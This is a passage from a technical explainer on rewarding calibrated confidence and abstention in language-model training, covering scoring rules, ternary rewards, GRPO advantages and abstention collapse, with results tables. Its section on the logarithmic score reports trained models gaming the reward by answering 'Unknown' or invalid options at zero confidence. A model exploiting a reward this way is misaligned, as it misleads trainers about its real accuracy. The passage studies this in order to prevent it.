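The right penalty depends on the consequences of a wrong answer. Kalai and colleagues contrast inventing an acronym's expansion with misstating a lift's capacity limit. The direction of an error can matter too, since overstating the limit is worse than understating it. Kalai and colleagues consider the net score's 50% threshold better than no penalty but not appropriate everywhere.

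The people who deploy a model can often best estimate the harm of a wrong answer. Suppose a correct answer from a legal research tool saves a lawyer 10 minutes compared with an abstention, and a wrong one takes 40 minutes to discover and undo. The penalty should be 4, with a threshold of 80%. If the lawyer checks every answer anyway and a wrong one wastes only 5 minutes, the penalty should be 0.5 and the threshold 33%. The designer of a public benchmark can't make this calculation for every user. AA-Omniscience applies the same penalty to health, law and software, although a wrong drug dose and a wrong version number can have very different consequences.

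Artificial Analysis argued in its launch announcement, *AA-Omniscience* (2025), that models should never make up factual information, but that attempts that might fail are useful in work such as coding new features. A developer can test a program and discard it if it fails, which is harder to do with an invented fact.

Jackson and colleagues had a different reason for suggesting a lower penalty. At launch, a model that abstained on every question would have come fourth, and a penalty of 0.5 would give models that answer more room to score above it. A model that answered everything and got half right would score 25 instead of zero. The ranking would then compare useful models better, but the confidence threshold for answering would fall to 33%. A designer who changes the penalty to spread out the scores also changes how confident a model should be before it answers.

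A benchmark can publish results for several penalties instead of choosing one. With a closed rubric, this requires no extra runs, because readers can apply any penalty to the same counts of correct and wrong answers. An open rubric needs a new run for each penalty, since the model should respond differently each time. The full experiment by Kalai and colleagues, which covered four models and four penalties as well as the closed-rubric runs, cost $2,779.

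The main weakness of open rubrics is that they don't resemble ordinary use. Kalai and colleagues concede that users rarely state a confidence threshold. Someone who asks about a lift's capacity expects the model to know that a mistake could be dangerous. A model could respond correctly to every stated penalty in a test and still guess when a user asks the same question without stating a penalty.

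A closed-rubric test could measure this judgment directly by attaching a high penalty to the lift question and a low one to the acronym question, without telling the model either value. Kalai and colleagues consider this possible but difficult, because someone would have to assess how harmful each error is. The company deploying a model could also put a penalty in its standing instructions, so users wouldn't have to state one. The SimpleQA experiment doesn't test this, since the researchers attached the rubric to each question.

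## Rewarding stated confidence as well as correctness

Under an error penalty, a model must either answer or abstain, depending on whether its confidence meets a threshold that someone else has set. Developers can avoid this forced choice by asking the model for an answer and the probability, *q*, that the answer is right, then basing the reward on both. Each user can then decide how high *q* must be before relying on the answer.

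### Scoring a probability

A scoring rule turns a stated probability into a penalty once the outcome is known. The rule is proper if a model with probability *p* of being right gets the lowest average penalty when its stated probability *q* equals *p*. The Brier score, which dates from a 1950 paper on weather forecasting, is the squared difference between *q* and the outcome *z*, where *z* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. For a stated probability of 90%, the penalty is 0.01 if the answer is right and 0.81 if it is wrong.

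Squaring the gap is essential. Without it, a model with a 70% chance of being right would lose 0.42 on average by stating 70% confidence but only 0.30 by stating 100%.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract the Brier score from the usual point for correctness:

reward = *z* − (*q* − *z*)²

A right answer earns 1 − (1 − *q*)² and a wrong one loses *q*². On average, the model gets

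*p*[1 − (1 − *q*)²] − (1 − *p*)*q*² = 2*pq* − *q*² = *p*² − (*q* − *p*)².

The last term is zero only when *q* = *p*, which leaves *p*². Because *p*² rises with *p*, the model does best by giving its most likely answer and truthfully reporting its chance of being right. An answer with a 30% chance of being right averages 0.09 if the model states 30%, and −0.27 if it states 90%. If the model has another answer with a 50% chance, giving that one and stating 50% averages 0.25.

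The Brier reward is closely related to the error penalty. In the version of the penalty that gives a credit of *t* for abstaining, a response can be graded at every threshold *t* from 0 to 1, counting as an answer where its stated confidence *q* is above *t* and as an abstention elsewhere. Averaging these scores, doubling the result and subtracting 1 gives exactly the Brier reward. The Brier reward therefore trains a model for every threshold rather than the single one set by a fixed penalty. In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) prove more generally that, apart from constant offsets, any reward of this kind that favours both truthful confidence and best effort is a weighted mixture of error penalties.

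### Why the choice of rule matters

The logarithmic score is also proper. Its penalty is −ln *q* for a right answer and −ln(1 − *q*) for a wrong one. Subtracting this penalty from the point for correctness gives 1 + ln *q* for a right answer and ln(1 − *q*) for a wrong one. A model that has a 50% chance of being right and states 50% therefore averages 0.5 + ln 0.5, or about −0.19. It would score higher by giving a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence, which scores ln 1, or 0. The same is true whenever its chance of being right is below about 65%.

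Damani and colleagues derive the condition that prevents this. At any stated confidence *q*, the penalty on a right answer can exceed the penalty on a wrong one by at most the points for being right. For the Brier score, the difference between the penalties is 1 − 2*q*, which is never more than 1, so one point for correctness is just enough. For the logarithmic score, the difference grows without limit as *q* approaches zero. Doubling the Brier score also breaks the condition, and the average reward becomes *p*(2*p* − 1), which is negative when *p* is between 0 and 50%.

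Removing the point for correctness is even worse. A answer that is certain to be wrong, given with zero confidence, then scores as well as one that is certain to be right, given with full confidence, and it is much easier to produce. When Damani and colleagues trained a model on the Brier score alone, its calibration was perfect but its accuracy fell to zero.

Tan and colleagues tested the rules on a 3-billion-parameter model, using a modified version of HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. The modified version removes some paragraphs at random, so the model often lacks the facts it needs. The table shows accuracy after training.

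| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness and Brier score | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness and doubled Brier score | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness and logarithmic score | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |

The losses are proportionally largest on hard questions, where the model's chance of being right is most often below the break-even point. The trained models sometimes answered only "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

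A faulty rule doesn't always do this much damage. On the original HotpotQA, with every paragraph present, Tan and colleagues found that neither faulty rule lowered accuracy by much more than a point. When Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model, its accuracy on HotpotQA was 59.5% with the logarithmic score and 62.1% with the Brier score. But in an artificial guessing game with five options and very little information, the logarithmic score led the model to choose an invalid option with zero confidence nearly every time. Damani and colleagues suggest the outcome depends on the data and model size. Since the Brier reward is no harder to compute, there is little reason to risk using one of the other rules.

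A designer who considers overconfidence worse than underconfidence can choose a rule that penalizes it more. One of Tan and colleagues' rewards gives *q* for a right answer and *q* + ln(1 − *q*) for a wrong one, where *q* is the stated confidence. If the model has a 70% chance of being right, stating 90% instead of 70% lowers its average reward by 0.13, while stating 50% lowers it by 0.05. Under the Brier reward, either misstatement lowers it by 0.04. The asymmetric rule satisfies the condition for best effort, yet it reduced accuracy on the easy problems in one mathematics set from 53% to 33%, so meeting that condition doesn't guarantee that training will go well.

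### Accuracy and calibration after training

In their main experiment, Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model, on 20,000 questions from their modified version of HotpotQA. A third of the questions came with both relevant paragraphs, a third with one and a third with neither. The model wrote its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong with the answer, and a confidence between 0 and 1. A second experiment used 15,000 mathematics problems. The researchers also trained models on the same questions with a reward for correctness only.

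The table gives calibration error in percentage points. "Other sets" are tests on material outside the training questions.

| Training questions | Reward | Accuracy | Calibration error | Accuracy, other sets | Calibration error, other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Correctness only | 63.0% | 37 | 53.9% | 46 |
| HotpotQA | Brier reward | 62.1% | 3 | 56.2% | 21 |
| Mathematics | Correctness only | 72.9% | 26 | 52.5% | 49 |
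| Mathematics | Brier reward | 72.7% | 10 | 50.9% | 25 |

The Brier reward barely reduced accuracy on the kind of question used in training. On the six other question sets in the HotpotQA experiment, the untrained model had a calibration error of 40 points. Training for correctness alone increased this error, while training with the Brier reward lowered it to 21 points, which is still large for a user who wants to act on the model's stated confidence.

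The comparison is somewhat uneven because the correctness-only models were not trained to state a confidence. Damani and colleagues obtained one by adding a sentence to the end of each response. Prompting the correctness-only HotpotQA model to analyse its uncertainty beforehand reduced its calibration error only from 37 to 34 points. The model trained with the Brier reward had an error of 9 even without the analysis, so most of the improvement came from the training. A separate 7-billion-parameter model, trained only to predict whether the correctness-only model's answers were right, did nearly as well, with errors of 7 points on HotpotQA and 24 elsewhere. A developer able to run two models could use this method and leave the reward for answers unchanged.

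### Attempts to repeat the result

Three groups retested the Brier reward in 2026 on a newer model, Qwen3-8B: Ma, Wen and colleagues (*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*), Wang, Luo and colleagues (*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*), and Fan, Gao and colleagues (*Beyond Verbalized Confidence*). Each cell gives the result with a correctness-only reward, then with the Brier reward.

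| Rerun | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, mathematics | 64.2% → 65.3% | 32 → 14 |
| Ma and colleagues, mathematics | 57.4% → 56.5% | 37 → 14 |
| Fan and colleagues, mathematics | 70.6% → 68.2% | 20 → 16 |
| Fan and colleagues, programming | 58.1% → 55.3% | 18 → 8 |

Calibration improved in every rerun, but accuracy fell in some, contrary to the claim that the method preserves it. Fan and colleagues' result deserves the most weight because they averaged three training runs per method. The largest single drop, from 40.0% to 32.8% in Ma and colleagues' rerun, was on AIME 2024, a competition with only 30 problems, so the difference is about two problems.

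Ma and colleagues' explanation is that when a model is overconfident, training can lower its average confidence by making its most confident responses less likely. Those responses also tend to be the correct ones, so accuracy falls. Damani and colleagues' proof concerns the best possible policy, where no such conflict exists, and doesn't cover how training reaches it.

Ma and colleagues therefore reward the words of the reasoning and answer only for correctness, and reward the stated confidence separately. In their own tests, this matched the accuracy of ordinary training, with a calibration error of 13 points. When Fan and colleagues tested the method, accuracy held up, but calibration error on mathematics was 22 points, no better than with a reward for correctness alone. The confidence reward may contribute to this error because it uses the absolute gap, rather than the squared gap, between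 the stated confidence and a target. The target mixes the response's own outcome with the success rate of all the responses to the same question. If the two have equal weight and the model is right 70% of the time, stating 85% earns more than stating 70%.

Another problem is that trained models use only a few confidence values. Wang and colleagues sampled responses from three models before training, and fewer than 5% stated a confidence below 50%. Reinforcement learning can reward only what a model produces, so a model that almost never outputs "30%" gets almost no training in when to output it. After training with the Brier reward, Qwen3-8B's accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard set of mathematics problems than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

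Wang and colleagues reduced this problem by first fine-tuning the model on examples that covered the whole range of confidence. Calibration error after training with the Brier reward fell from 14 points to 9 on mathematics and from 31 to 18 on other subjects, with slightly higher accuracy. Fan and colleagues replaced the written number with two reserved symbols, one for high confidence and one for low. Their method uses the relative probability the model assigns to the two symbols, which can take any value between 0 and 1. *RL-ARC* (2026) keeps the Brier score but also uses the confidence a model states during its reasoning.

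### A probability or an abstention

A stated probability suits users with different needs. A guess at a half-remembered film title is worth showing at 60% confidence, while a legal research tool with an 80% threshold can discard a citation with the same confidence. With a fixed penalty, the developer would have to choose one threshold for both.

Damani and colleagues compared the two approaches by training another model with 1 point for a correct answer, 0.5 for an abstention and 0 for a wrong answer. On HotpotQA it was as accurate as the model trained with the Brier reward, but its calibration error was 31 points instead of 3. For this test, the researchers told the model trained with the abstention reward never to abstain and asked it to state its confidence, which it hadn't been trained to do. The result shows that an abstention reward doesn't teach a model to state probabilities, but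 it doesn't show which model would give users fewer false answers.

Fan and colleagues' results allow a more direct test. They kept the 80% of answers with the highest confidence and measured how many were right:

| Training | Mathematics | Programming | Usable thresholds (mathematics, programming) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 91.5% | 65.2% | 21, 17 |
| Brier reward | 91.0% | 60.8% | 15, 12 |
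| Two-symbol method | 96.2% | 68.6% | 372, 932 |

At this coverage, the Brier reward gave no advantage over ordinary training, despite its better calibration. It did help on mathematics when Fan and colleagues kept only the most confident half of the answers, of which 95.2% were right, compared with 92.7% under ordinary training. A model's stated confidence can match its accuracy on average without being lower for wrong answers than for right ones, and a threshold works only if both are true. A developer who plans to filter answers should therefore measure selective risk at the intended coverage as well as calibration error.

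Stated confidence also helps only if someone acts on it. Under the Brier reward, even an answer with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.01 on average, so the model never gains by withholding an answer. A reader who ignores the stated confidence is no better off than with a model that guesses. None of these training experiments tested how users respond to it. Software could compare *q* with a threshold and show "I don't know" when *q* is too low, so that the system abstains without the model being retrained.

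Tan and colleagues leave open whether a model should respond to an unanswerable question with "not enough information" at 100% confidence or speculate with a confidence near zero. In practice, which response scores better depends on the answer key. If the key counts "not enough information" as correct, that reply can earn the full point. If it doesn't, the same reply at 100% confidence loses a full point under the Brier reward, while a guess with a confidence near zero scores about zero.

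### Confidence in words and in long answers

People usually express doubt in words, and a reward can score words if the designer assigns them probabilities. Wang and colleagues trained a version of their model to say "low", "medium" or "high" instead of giving a number to two decimal places. Compared with numbers, words gave a higher calibration error on mathematics (18 points against 14) but a lower one on other subjects (24 against 33). Words were worse at separating right answers from wrong ones on both.

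Free text contains many more hedges, and readers interpret them differently. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) builds a dictionary of confidence expressions. A language model lists expressions from "I have no idea" to "without a doubt", and three smaller models rate how confident sentences containing them sound, from 0 to 100, ignoring whether the content is true. Each expression gets a distribution of ratings instead of a single number. If "probably" sounds like 60% to one reader and 80% to another, a wrong answer containing it has a Brier score of 0.36 or 0.64, depending on which reader's interpretation is used. The ratings also have to match how the model's users interpret the expressions, or a reward based on the ratings would teach the model the wrong words. A preference reward that penalizes hedging could also counteract the training.

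In a long answer, a stated probability could refer to the whole answer or to each claim in it. If a biography contains ten independent claims, each with a 95% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is only about 60%. A single "60%" at the end is accurate, but it makes a mostly reliable text look doubtful, and the reader can't tell from it which claim to check.

Scoring each sentence separately avoids this. Tan and colleagues describe a method by Zhang and colleagues in which the model states its confidence in each sentence, a judge decides whether the sentence is factually correct, and the reward is the logarithmic score. Because there is no separate point for correctness, a false sentence marked 0% earns the same reward as a true one marked 100%.

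Applying the Brier reward to each sentence would fix that, but it would also reward padding. Five claims that each have a 90% chance of being right earn 0.81 each on average. Adding five trivial claims that are certain to be right raises the total from 4.05 to 9.05 and the average from 0.81 to about 0.91, though the reader learns nothing useful. The designer would also need to score whether each claim helps to answer the question, which a scoring rule for probabilities doesn't measure.

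## Training with a reward for abstaining

A developer who wants the model itself to say "I don't know" can reward abstention directly in reinforcement learning, instead of training the model to state its confidence and applying a threshold afterwards. Developers usually use a ternary reward, such as 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. This is the net score used as a reward, so a model should answer when it is more than 50% sure. This reward more than halved the errors of an 8-billion-parameter model in one experiment, but in another the same model learned to abstain on everything. Much of the difference comes from how the training algorithm converts rewards into changes to the model.

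### From rewards to advantages

Most of these experiments use group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples a group of responses to each question and compares their rewards. A response's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, and advantages further from zero have a larger effect.

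A separate penalty, the anchor, grows as the model's output probabilities move away from those of its starting version.

Suppose a group of four responses contains three wrong answers and one abstention. Under binary grading, all four score 0, so every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the group. Under the ternary reward, the scores are −1, −1, −1 and 0, with a mean of −0.75 and a standard deviation of 0.433. The abstention's advantage is 0.75/0.433, or +1.73, and each error's is −0.25/0.433, or −0.58.

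If the abstention reward drops to −0.9, abstaining is barely better than being wrong. The distances from the mean shrink to a tenth, but the standard deviation does too, so the advantages are still +1.73 and −0.58. In a group without a correct answer, every abstention reward above the reward for an error produces the same advantages.

The exact reward for abstaining matters only when the group also contains a correct answer. With one correct answer, two wrong ones and one abstention, a reward of 0 gives the abstention an advantage of +0.30, while a reward of −0.9 gives it −0.50. A reward of 0 is above the group's mean whenever wrong answers outnumber correct ones, which produces the 50% threshold in training.

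### A ternary reward that reduced errors

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained two open models on CRAG, a set of factual questions, with and without retrieved documents. They trained one version of each model with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else, which normalization makes equivalent to binary grading, and the other with the ternary reward. A language model graded the responses. The paper's "truthfulness" score is the net score, and its "hallucination rate" is the share of all responses that were wrong.

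The results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with retrieved documents, in percent, were:

| Training | CRAG: correct | CRAG: wrong | CRAG: net score | Four test sets: correct | Four test sets: wrong | Four test sets: net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8 | 43.5 | 5.3 | 37.7 | 54.1 | −16.4 |
| Binary reward | 60.3 | 39.5 | 20.8 | 52.2 | 47.7 | 4.5 |
| Ternary reward | 56.6 | 19.4 | 37.2 | 44.4 | 18.8 | 25.6 |

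The binary reward produced the highest accuracy but reduced abstention on CRAG from 7.7% to 0.2%, much as Song and colleagues found with mathematics problems. The ternary reward raised abstention to 24%. The model trained with it gave 3.7 percentage points fewer correct answers on CRAG than the binary version but 20.1 points fewer wrong ones, so it scores higher at any error penalty above about 0.18.

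Without retrieved documents, the ternary reward taught Llama no new facts but led it to abstain on many questions it had been getting wrong. Its average accuracy went from 32.1% to 31.0%, while wrong answers fell from 53.1% to 20.5%. On difficult CRAG questions that almost no method could answer, the model trained with documents abstained 84.5% of the time, while the version trained with a binary reward was wrong on nearly all.

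Wei and colleagues also varied the abstention reward. When a correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns −1 and an abstention earns *a*, the confidence threshold is (*a* + 1)/2. The last column of the table, calculated from their results, uses an error penalty of 3, which suits someone who wants a 75% threshold.

| Abstention reward | Threshold | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Net score | Score at *L* = 3 |
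|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% | 30.8 | −23.0 |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% | 37.2 | −1.6 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% | 34.7 | 3.1 |

They conclude that 0 is the best reward and that 0.5 encourages too much abstention. But they judged the models by the net score, whose 50% threshold matches a reward of 0. For a user who needs 75% confidence, the model trained with a reward of 0.5 is the best of the three.

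The grader mattered more than the exact reward. When Wei and colleagues replaced the language model grader with a simple rule-based program, the trained model answered no questions correctly, answered 3.6% incorrectly and abstained on the rest. They attribute this to the program's coarser feedback. A grader that rejects correct answers because of their wording makes the model's answers seem less reliable than they are, which gives the model more reason to abstain.

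Larger open models also improved. Qwen2.5-32B's net score on CRAG rose from 29.1 to 40.0. Llama-3.3-70B's average over the four test sets rose from 22.1 to 29.9, and its wrong answers fell from 28.6% to 21.0%. GPT-5, without this training, scored 36.8 on the same tests and was wrong 28.3% of the time.

### When the model abstains on everything

The experiments in *KARL* used the same ternary reward and the same Llama model. The questions came from Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, and the model received no retrieved documents. Abstention rose rapidly while accuracy fell. With batches of 64 questions, the model soon abstained on everything. With larger batches, accuracy also dropped early, but less severely.

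The paper traces this abstention collapse to groups that contain only errors and abstentions. These were the most common of the groups that could affect abstention, and the abstentions in them always had a positive advantage. The model therefore became more likely to abstain before it had produced many correct answers. Once every response in a group is an abstention, all the rewards are equal, so the advantages are zero and the reward has no further effect.

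Even a very small reward for abstaining can lead a model to abstain almost every time. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to search Wikipedia before answering questions that require several facts. A correct answer earned 1 and a wrong one 0. When an abstention also earned 0, the trained model was correct 49.3% of the time. When it earned 0.05, the model abstained 99.9% of the time. Training normalized rewards within each group of responses, so when the rest of the group was wrong, an abstention received the same advantage at 0.05 as at 0.5. Without normalization, a reward of 0.05 would favor guessing whenever the model had more than a 5% chance of being correct.

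The outcome also depends on how accurate the model is before training. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) trained two small models on medical exam questions with four options and an added "I don't know". Before training, and without the added option, Granite-3.3-2B answered 46.8% of questions correctly and Qwen3-4B answered 67.5% correctly. The table shows how often each model abstained after training.

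| Abstention reward | Threshold | Granite-3.3-2B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 7% | 6.5% |
| 0 | 50% | 78% | 16% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 100% | 41% |

Granite abstained on most questions exactly when the threshold exceeded its starting accuracy. Qwen's starting accuracy was above all four thresholds, and it kept answering most questions. With only about 100 test questions, small differences in the table could be sampling noise, but the jump from 7% to 78% is too large for that.

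### Why the anchor doesn't prevent collapse

If a model starts out answering most questions, the anchor should keep it from abstaining on all of them. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* explains mathematically why the anchor can fail.

The paper treats each response as a choice between answering, with probability *s*, and abstaining. Training adjusts the log-odds of answering, *v* = ln(*s*/(1 − *s*)). The gradient is the rate at which the training objective changes as *v* changes, and it sets the size and direction of each adjustment. For a question that the model gets right with probability *p*, under an error penalty *L*, the gradient is

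*s*(1 − *s*) × [*p* − *L*(1 − *p*) − *β*(*v* − *v*₀)].

The first part of the bracket is the average score for answering. The second is the anchor's pull towards the starting value *v*₀, with strength *β*. Both are multiplied by *s*(1 − *s*), which is 0.25 when the model answers half the time, about 0.01 when it answers 1% of the time and 0.0001 when it answers 0.01% of the time.

Suppose the model starts by answering 88% of the time. When its answer rate has fallen to 50%, the anchor's pull, before multiplying by *β*, is 0.50. At 0.01%, the model is much further from its starting point, but the pull is only 0.0011. The reward's gradient also shrinks, so neither the anchor nor the reward can quickly restore answering.

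The anchor's total penalty is also small. For this model, abstaining on everything adds a penalty of *β* × ln(1/0.12), or about 0.002 points per question with a typical *β* of 0.001. Penalizing the divergence in the opposite direction would keep the model answering some of the time, because that penalty grows without limit as the probability of answering approaches zero, but standard training doesn't use it.

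Collapse occurs in this model only if answering every question loses points on average, abstention is a separate action, and different questions share the part of the model that decides whether to answer. If each question had its own independent setting, the model would learn the correct threshold.

The paper's simulations illustrate the effect of sharing. A model has a 90% chance of being right on half the questions and a 20% chance on the other half. With an error penalty of 4.5, answering an easy question averages +0.45 and answering a hard one averages −3.40. The best policy answers only the easy half and averages 0.225 points over all questions. But the hard questions push the model towards abstention about 7.5 times as strongly, and the shared part carries this push over to the easy questions, so the model answers fewer of those too. Its mean reward rises steadily from −1.475 to 0 as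 it goes from answering every question to answering none.

Normalization adds a further problem when answers become rare. If a group of eight contains one answer and seven abstentions, the answer's advantage is +2.65 if it is right and −2.65 if it is wrong, whatever the error penalty. The designer may have chosen a penalty of 4 to set an 80% threshold, but in these groups the threshold is 50%. Discarding groups that contain only abstentions and sampling new ones doesn't solve the underlying problem, because each training step becomes more effective only by using more responses, and the expected change per response stays the same.

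To test the theory on language models, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-1.5B three times on a mixture in which answering everything lost points. Within ten training steps, the model's median probability of answering fell from essentially 100% to below 1% on 500 separate questions that it usually got right. Normalization could not have caused the drop, because the training algorithm does not divide by the standard deviation. When the researchers forced the model to answer, it was still right 94 to 97% of the time. In a control run, they removed the reward signal from the hard training questions, and the model kept answering. At the end of the original run, the gradients from both the reward and the anchor were practically zero.

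A single run with a 7-billion-parameter model also collapsed within ten steps but recovered after more than 6,000, so collapse is not always permanent, though few developers would wait that long. One limitation of the experiments is that the researchers chose the training mixture to meet the first condition. Another is that the model had to choose between answering and abstaining with its first word, so the experiments did not test free-form abstentions.

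The theory helps reconcile these results with those of Wei and colleagues. On CRAG with retrieved documents, the untrained Llama already gave more correct answers than wrong ones, so answering gained points on average. Without documents, its net score was slightly negative, at −4.4, but training still did not collapse. On Natural Questions, where training did collapse, the starting net score was −16.6. A negative starting score can therefore signal a risk of collapse, but it does not reliably predict one.

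### Adjusting the reward to the question

A fixed reward for abstaining is the same whether the model nearly always answers a question correctly or never does. Three of the remedies use the model's success rate to strengthen or weaken the incentive to abstain.

In *KARL*, correct answers earn 1 and errors get −1. Abstentions earn 1 if the group contains no correct answers, and get −1 otherwise. This could still cause collapse early on, so for the first half of training the method uses binary grading on half of the questions. Groups with only errors and abstentions have no effect under binary grading, which gives the model time to improve its answers.

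Both parts of that mixture are necessary. Without binary grading in the first stage, accuracy on Natural Questions was 36.0% instead of 42.7%. With binary grading on every question in that stage, the model stopped abstaining, and the second stage couldn't restore abstention because there was none to reward. Training on questions that the model already got right about 90% of the time also failed, as the model abstained on 0.5% of the test questions and got 51% wrong.

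This reward implies a confidence threshold for answering that depends on the size of the group. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of being right on each attempt, and the other seven responses in its group are all attempts. At least one of the seven will be right 79% of the time, so abstaining would usually lose a point. Before normalization, abstaining and answering have about the same average reward in this case, so the break-even point for a group of eight is about 20%. For a group of four, it is about 32%. A developer who wants the model to answer only when it is at least 80% confident would therefore be using a reward that encourages far less certain answers.

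Zhang and colleagues instead set the abstention reward for each question before training. They estimate the model's chance *p* of answering correctly and give abstention a base reward of 1 − *p*^*γ*. Lowering the exponent *γ*, which they call the "courage" factor, makes the model less inclined to abstain. If the model has a 30% chance of answering correctly, the base reward is 0.70 when *γ* is 1 and 0.21 when *γ* is 0.2. Answering earns 0.30 on average, so the first setting favours abstaining and the second favours answering.

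A second adjustment compares the share of abstentions in each batch with the share that the estimates imply. If the model abstains too often, the reward for abstaining falls, possibly below zero. For example, if the base reward is 0.2 for every question, the expected abstention rate is 20%, and the reward becomes negative once the model abstains on more than a third of the batch. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a possible side effect is more abstention on minority cultures and other topics the model knows less about.

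The third method, *TIAR*, keeps the ternary reward unchanged and adds 1 − 2*p* to the abstention's advantage after normalization, where *p* is now the share of attempts in the group that were correct. Changing the reward itself would also shift the group's mean and weaken the training signal from rare correct answers. When the researchers tried that, average accuracy was 0.76 percentage points lower than with the ordinary ternary reward.

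The table shows the advantage each of these methods gives the abstention in the two example groups of four. For Zhang and colleagues' method, the first figure uses an abstention reward of 0.2 and the second uses −0.2.

| Method | Three wrong, one abstention | One correct, two wrong, one abstention |
|---|---|---|
| Binary grading | 0 | −0.58 |
| Ternary reward | +1.73 | +0.30 |
| *KARL*, second stage | +1.73 | −0.58 |
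| Zhang and colleagues | +1.73 or −1.73 | −0.24 or −0.85 |
| *TIAR* | +2.73 | +0.63 |

Only the batch adjustment by Zhang and colleagues can reverse the push towards abstention in the first group. It works only if the group includes some answers, because the advantages are all zero when every response is an abstention. *TIAR*'s adjustment strengthens the push in the first group, so it is better suited to controlling where a model abstains than to preventing collapse.

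The first two methods each improved on a fixed abstention reward, to different degrees:

| Test and reward | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, fixed ternary reward | 34.9% | 11.5% | 53.6% |
| Natural Questions, *KARL* | 42.7% | 16.7% | 40.6% |
| Search questions, fixed abstention reward of 0.2 | 48.8% | 27.3% | 23.9% |
| Search questions, Zhang and colleagues with *γ* = 0.2 | 52.9% | 27.9% | 19.2% |

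*KARL*'s method produced 7.8 percentage points more correct answers than the fixed reward but also 5.2 points more wrong ones, so it is better only at error penalties below 1.5, or thresholds below 60%. The method by Zhang and colleagues produced 4.1 points more correct answers and 0.6 points more wrong ones, which is worthwhile up to a threshold of about 87%. This comparison uses their best setting of *γ*, and both of their models had first learned to search by imitating a stronger model.

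*TIAR*'s gains are hard to distinguish from chance. On Llama-3.1-8B, it had a higher F1 score for abstention than the ternary reward on 17 of *AbstentionBench*'s 31 subsets, and its average accuracy was nearly identical (72.6% against 72.7%). The result comes from a single training run on 656 questions.

### Teaching the model to abstain first

Reinforcement learning can't reward an abstention that the model never produces. Jha and colleagues found that Granite-3.3-2B almost never abstained on open-ended mathematics problems, even when the prompt allowed it. After reinforcement learning with an abstention reward of −0.25, the model was right 66% of the time, wrong 34% of the time, and never abstained.

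They therefore tried a warm-up, fine-tuning the model on examples in which "I don't know" replaced a random 30% of the answers. After reinforcement learning with a reward of −0.5, the model abstained on 39% of the problems, got 35% right and got 26% wrong. The warm-up made abstention possible, but the model without it scores higher at any error penalty below about 3.9, which corresponds to a threshold of just under 80%.

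Replacing only the model's wrong answers with "I don't know" led to fewer right answers and more wrong ones than replacing answers at random. The model abstained in about 60% of its responses after the warm-up, and it ended with 21.3% right and 33.7% wrong. Jha and colleagues blame the excess of abstentions and suggest using fewer "I don't know" examples, around 20 to 30% for this method and 10 to 20% for random replacement.

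Zhang and colleagues instead warmed up their model on 5,000 examples of successful searching. With a fixed abstention reward of 0.2, this model abstained 23.9% of the time, while a model without the warm-up abstained 92.1% of the time and gave no correct answers. With a reward of 0.8, the warmed-up model still abstained only 44.1% of the time. A model that can already do the task produces more groups with a correct answer, so training doesn't begin by pushing almost uniformly towards abstention.

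### Stopping partway through

A developer can also add abstention without changing the model's weights. In *Knowing When to Quit*, Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026) trained a small separate network to read the model's internal activity as it works on a problem. After each token (a word or part of a word), the network estimates the chance that the final answer will be right. If the estimate falls below a chosen abstention reward, the system stops and abstains.

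If a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong one earns 0, the confidence threshold equals the abstention reward. For example, a solution may look 60% likely to succeed at first and 20% likely after an algebra mistake. With an abstention reward of 0.3, the system would stop after the mistake, but it would have continued if it had decided from the problem alone. Davidov and colleagues prove that, with perfect estimates, stopping when confidence falls below the threshold never scores lower on average than always finishing. It can score lower than checking at a fixed later point, however, if solutions that start poorly often end up correct.

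The method was tested on OlympiadBench, a set of competition mathematics problems, at several abstention rates. When Phi-3, a 4-billion-parameter model, abstained on 90% of the problems, it got 64% of the rest right, compared with 34% with other abstention methods. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 got 91% right, compared with 75%. Over 1,000 problems, Phi-3 would give about 64 correct answers and 36 wrong ones at that rate, whereas without abstaining it would give about 160 correct and 840 wrong.

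The small network can be wrong about a solution, but it can't cause abstention collapse because it doesn't change the model's own behaviour. The threshold is also easy to adjust after training. The main drawback is that the system has to run the extra network and have access to the model's internal activity.

### Choices for the trainer, and what to monitor

The evidence for all these methods comes from open models with up to 70 billion parameters, and the experiments on collapse and its remedies used models with 1.5 to 8 billion. The order of the choices should matter for larger models too, but the best settings may differ.

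1. **Decide whether the model needs to learn to abstain.** If software can withhold doubtful answers, a separate network or a trained confidence score avoids the risk of collapse.
2. **Set the threshold.** With 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, a threshold *t* requires an abstention reward of 2*t* − 1. For 80% confidence, the reward is 0.6.
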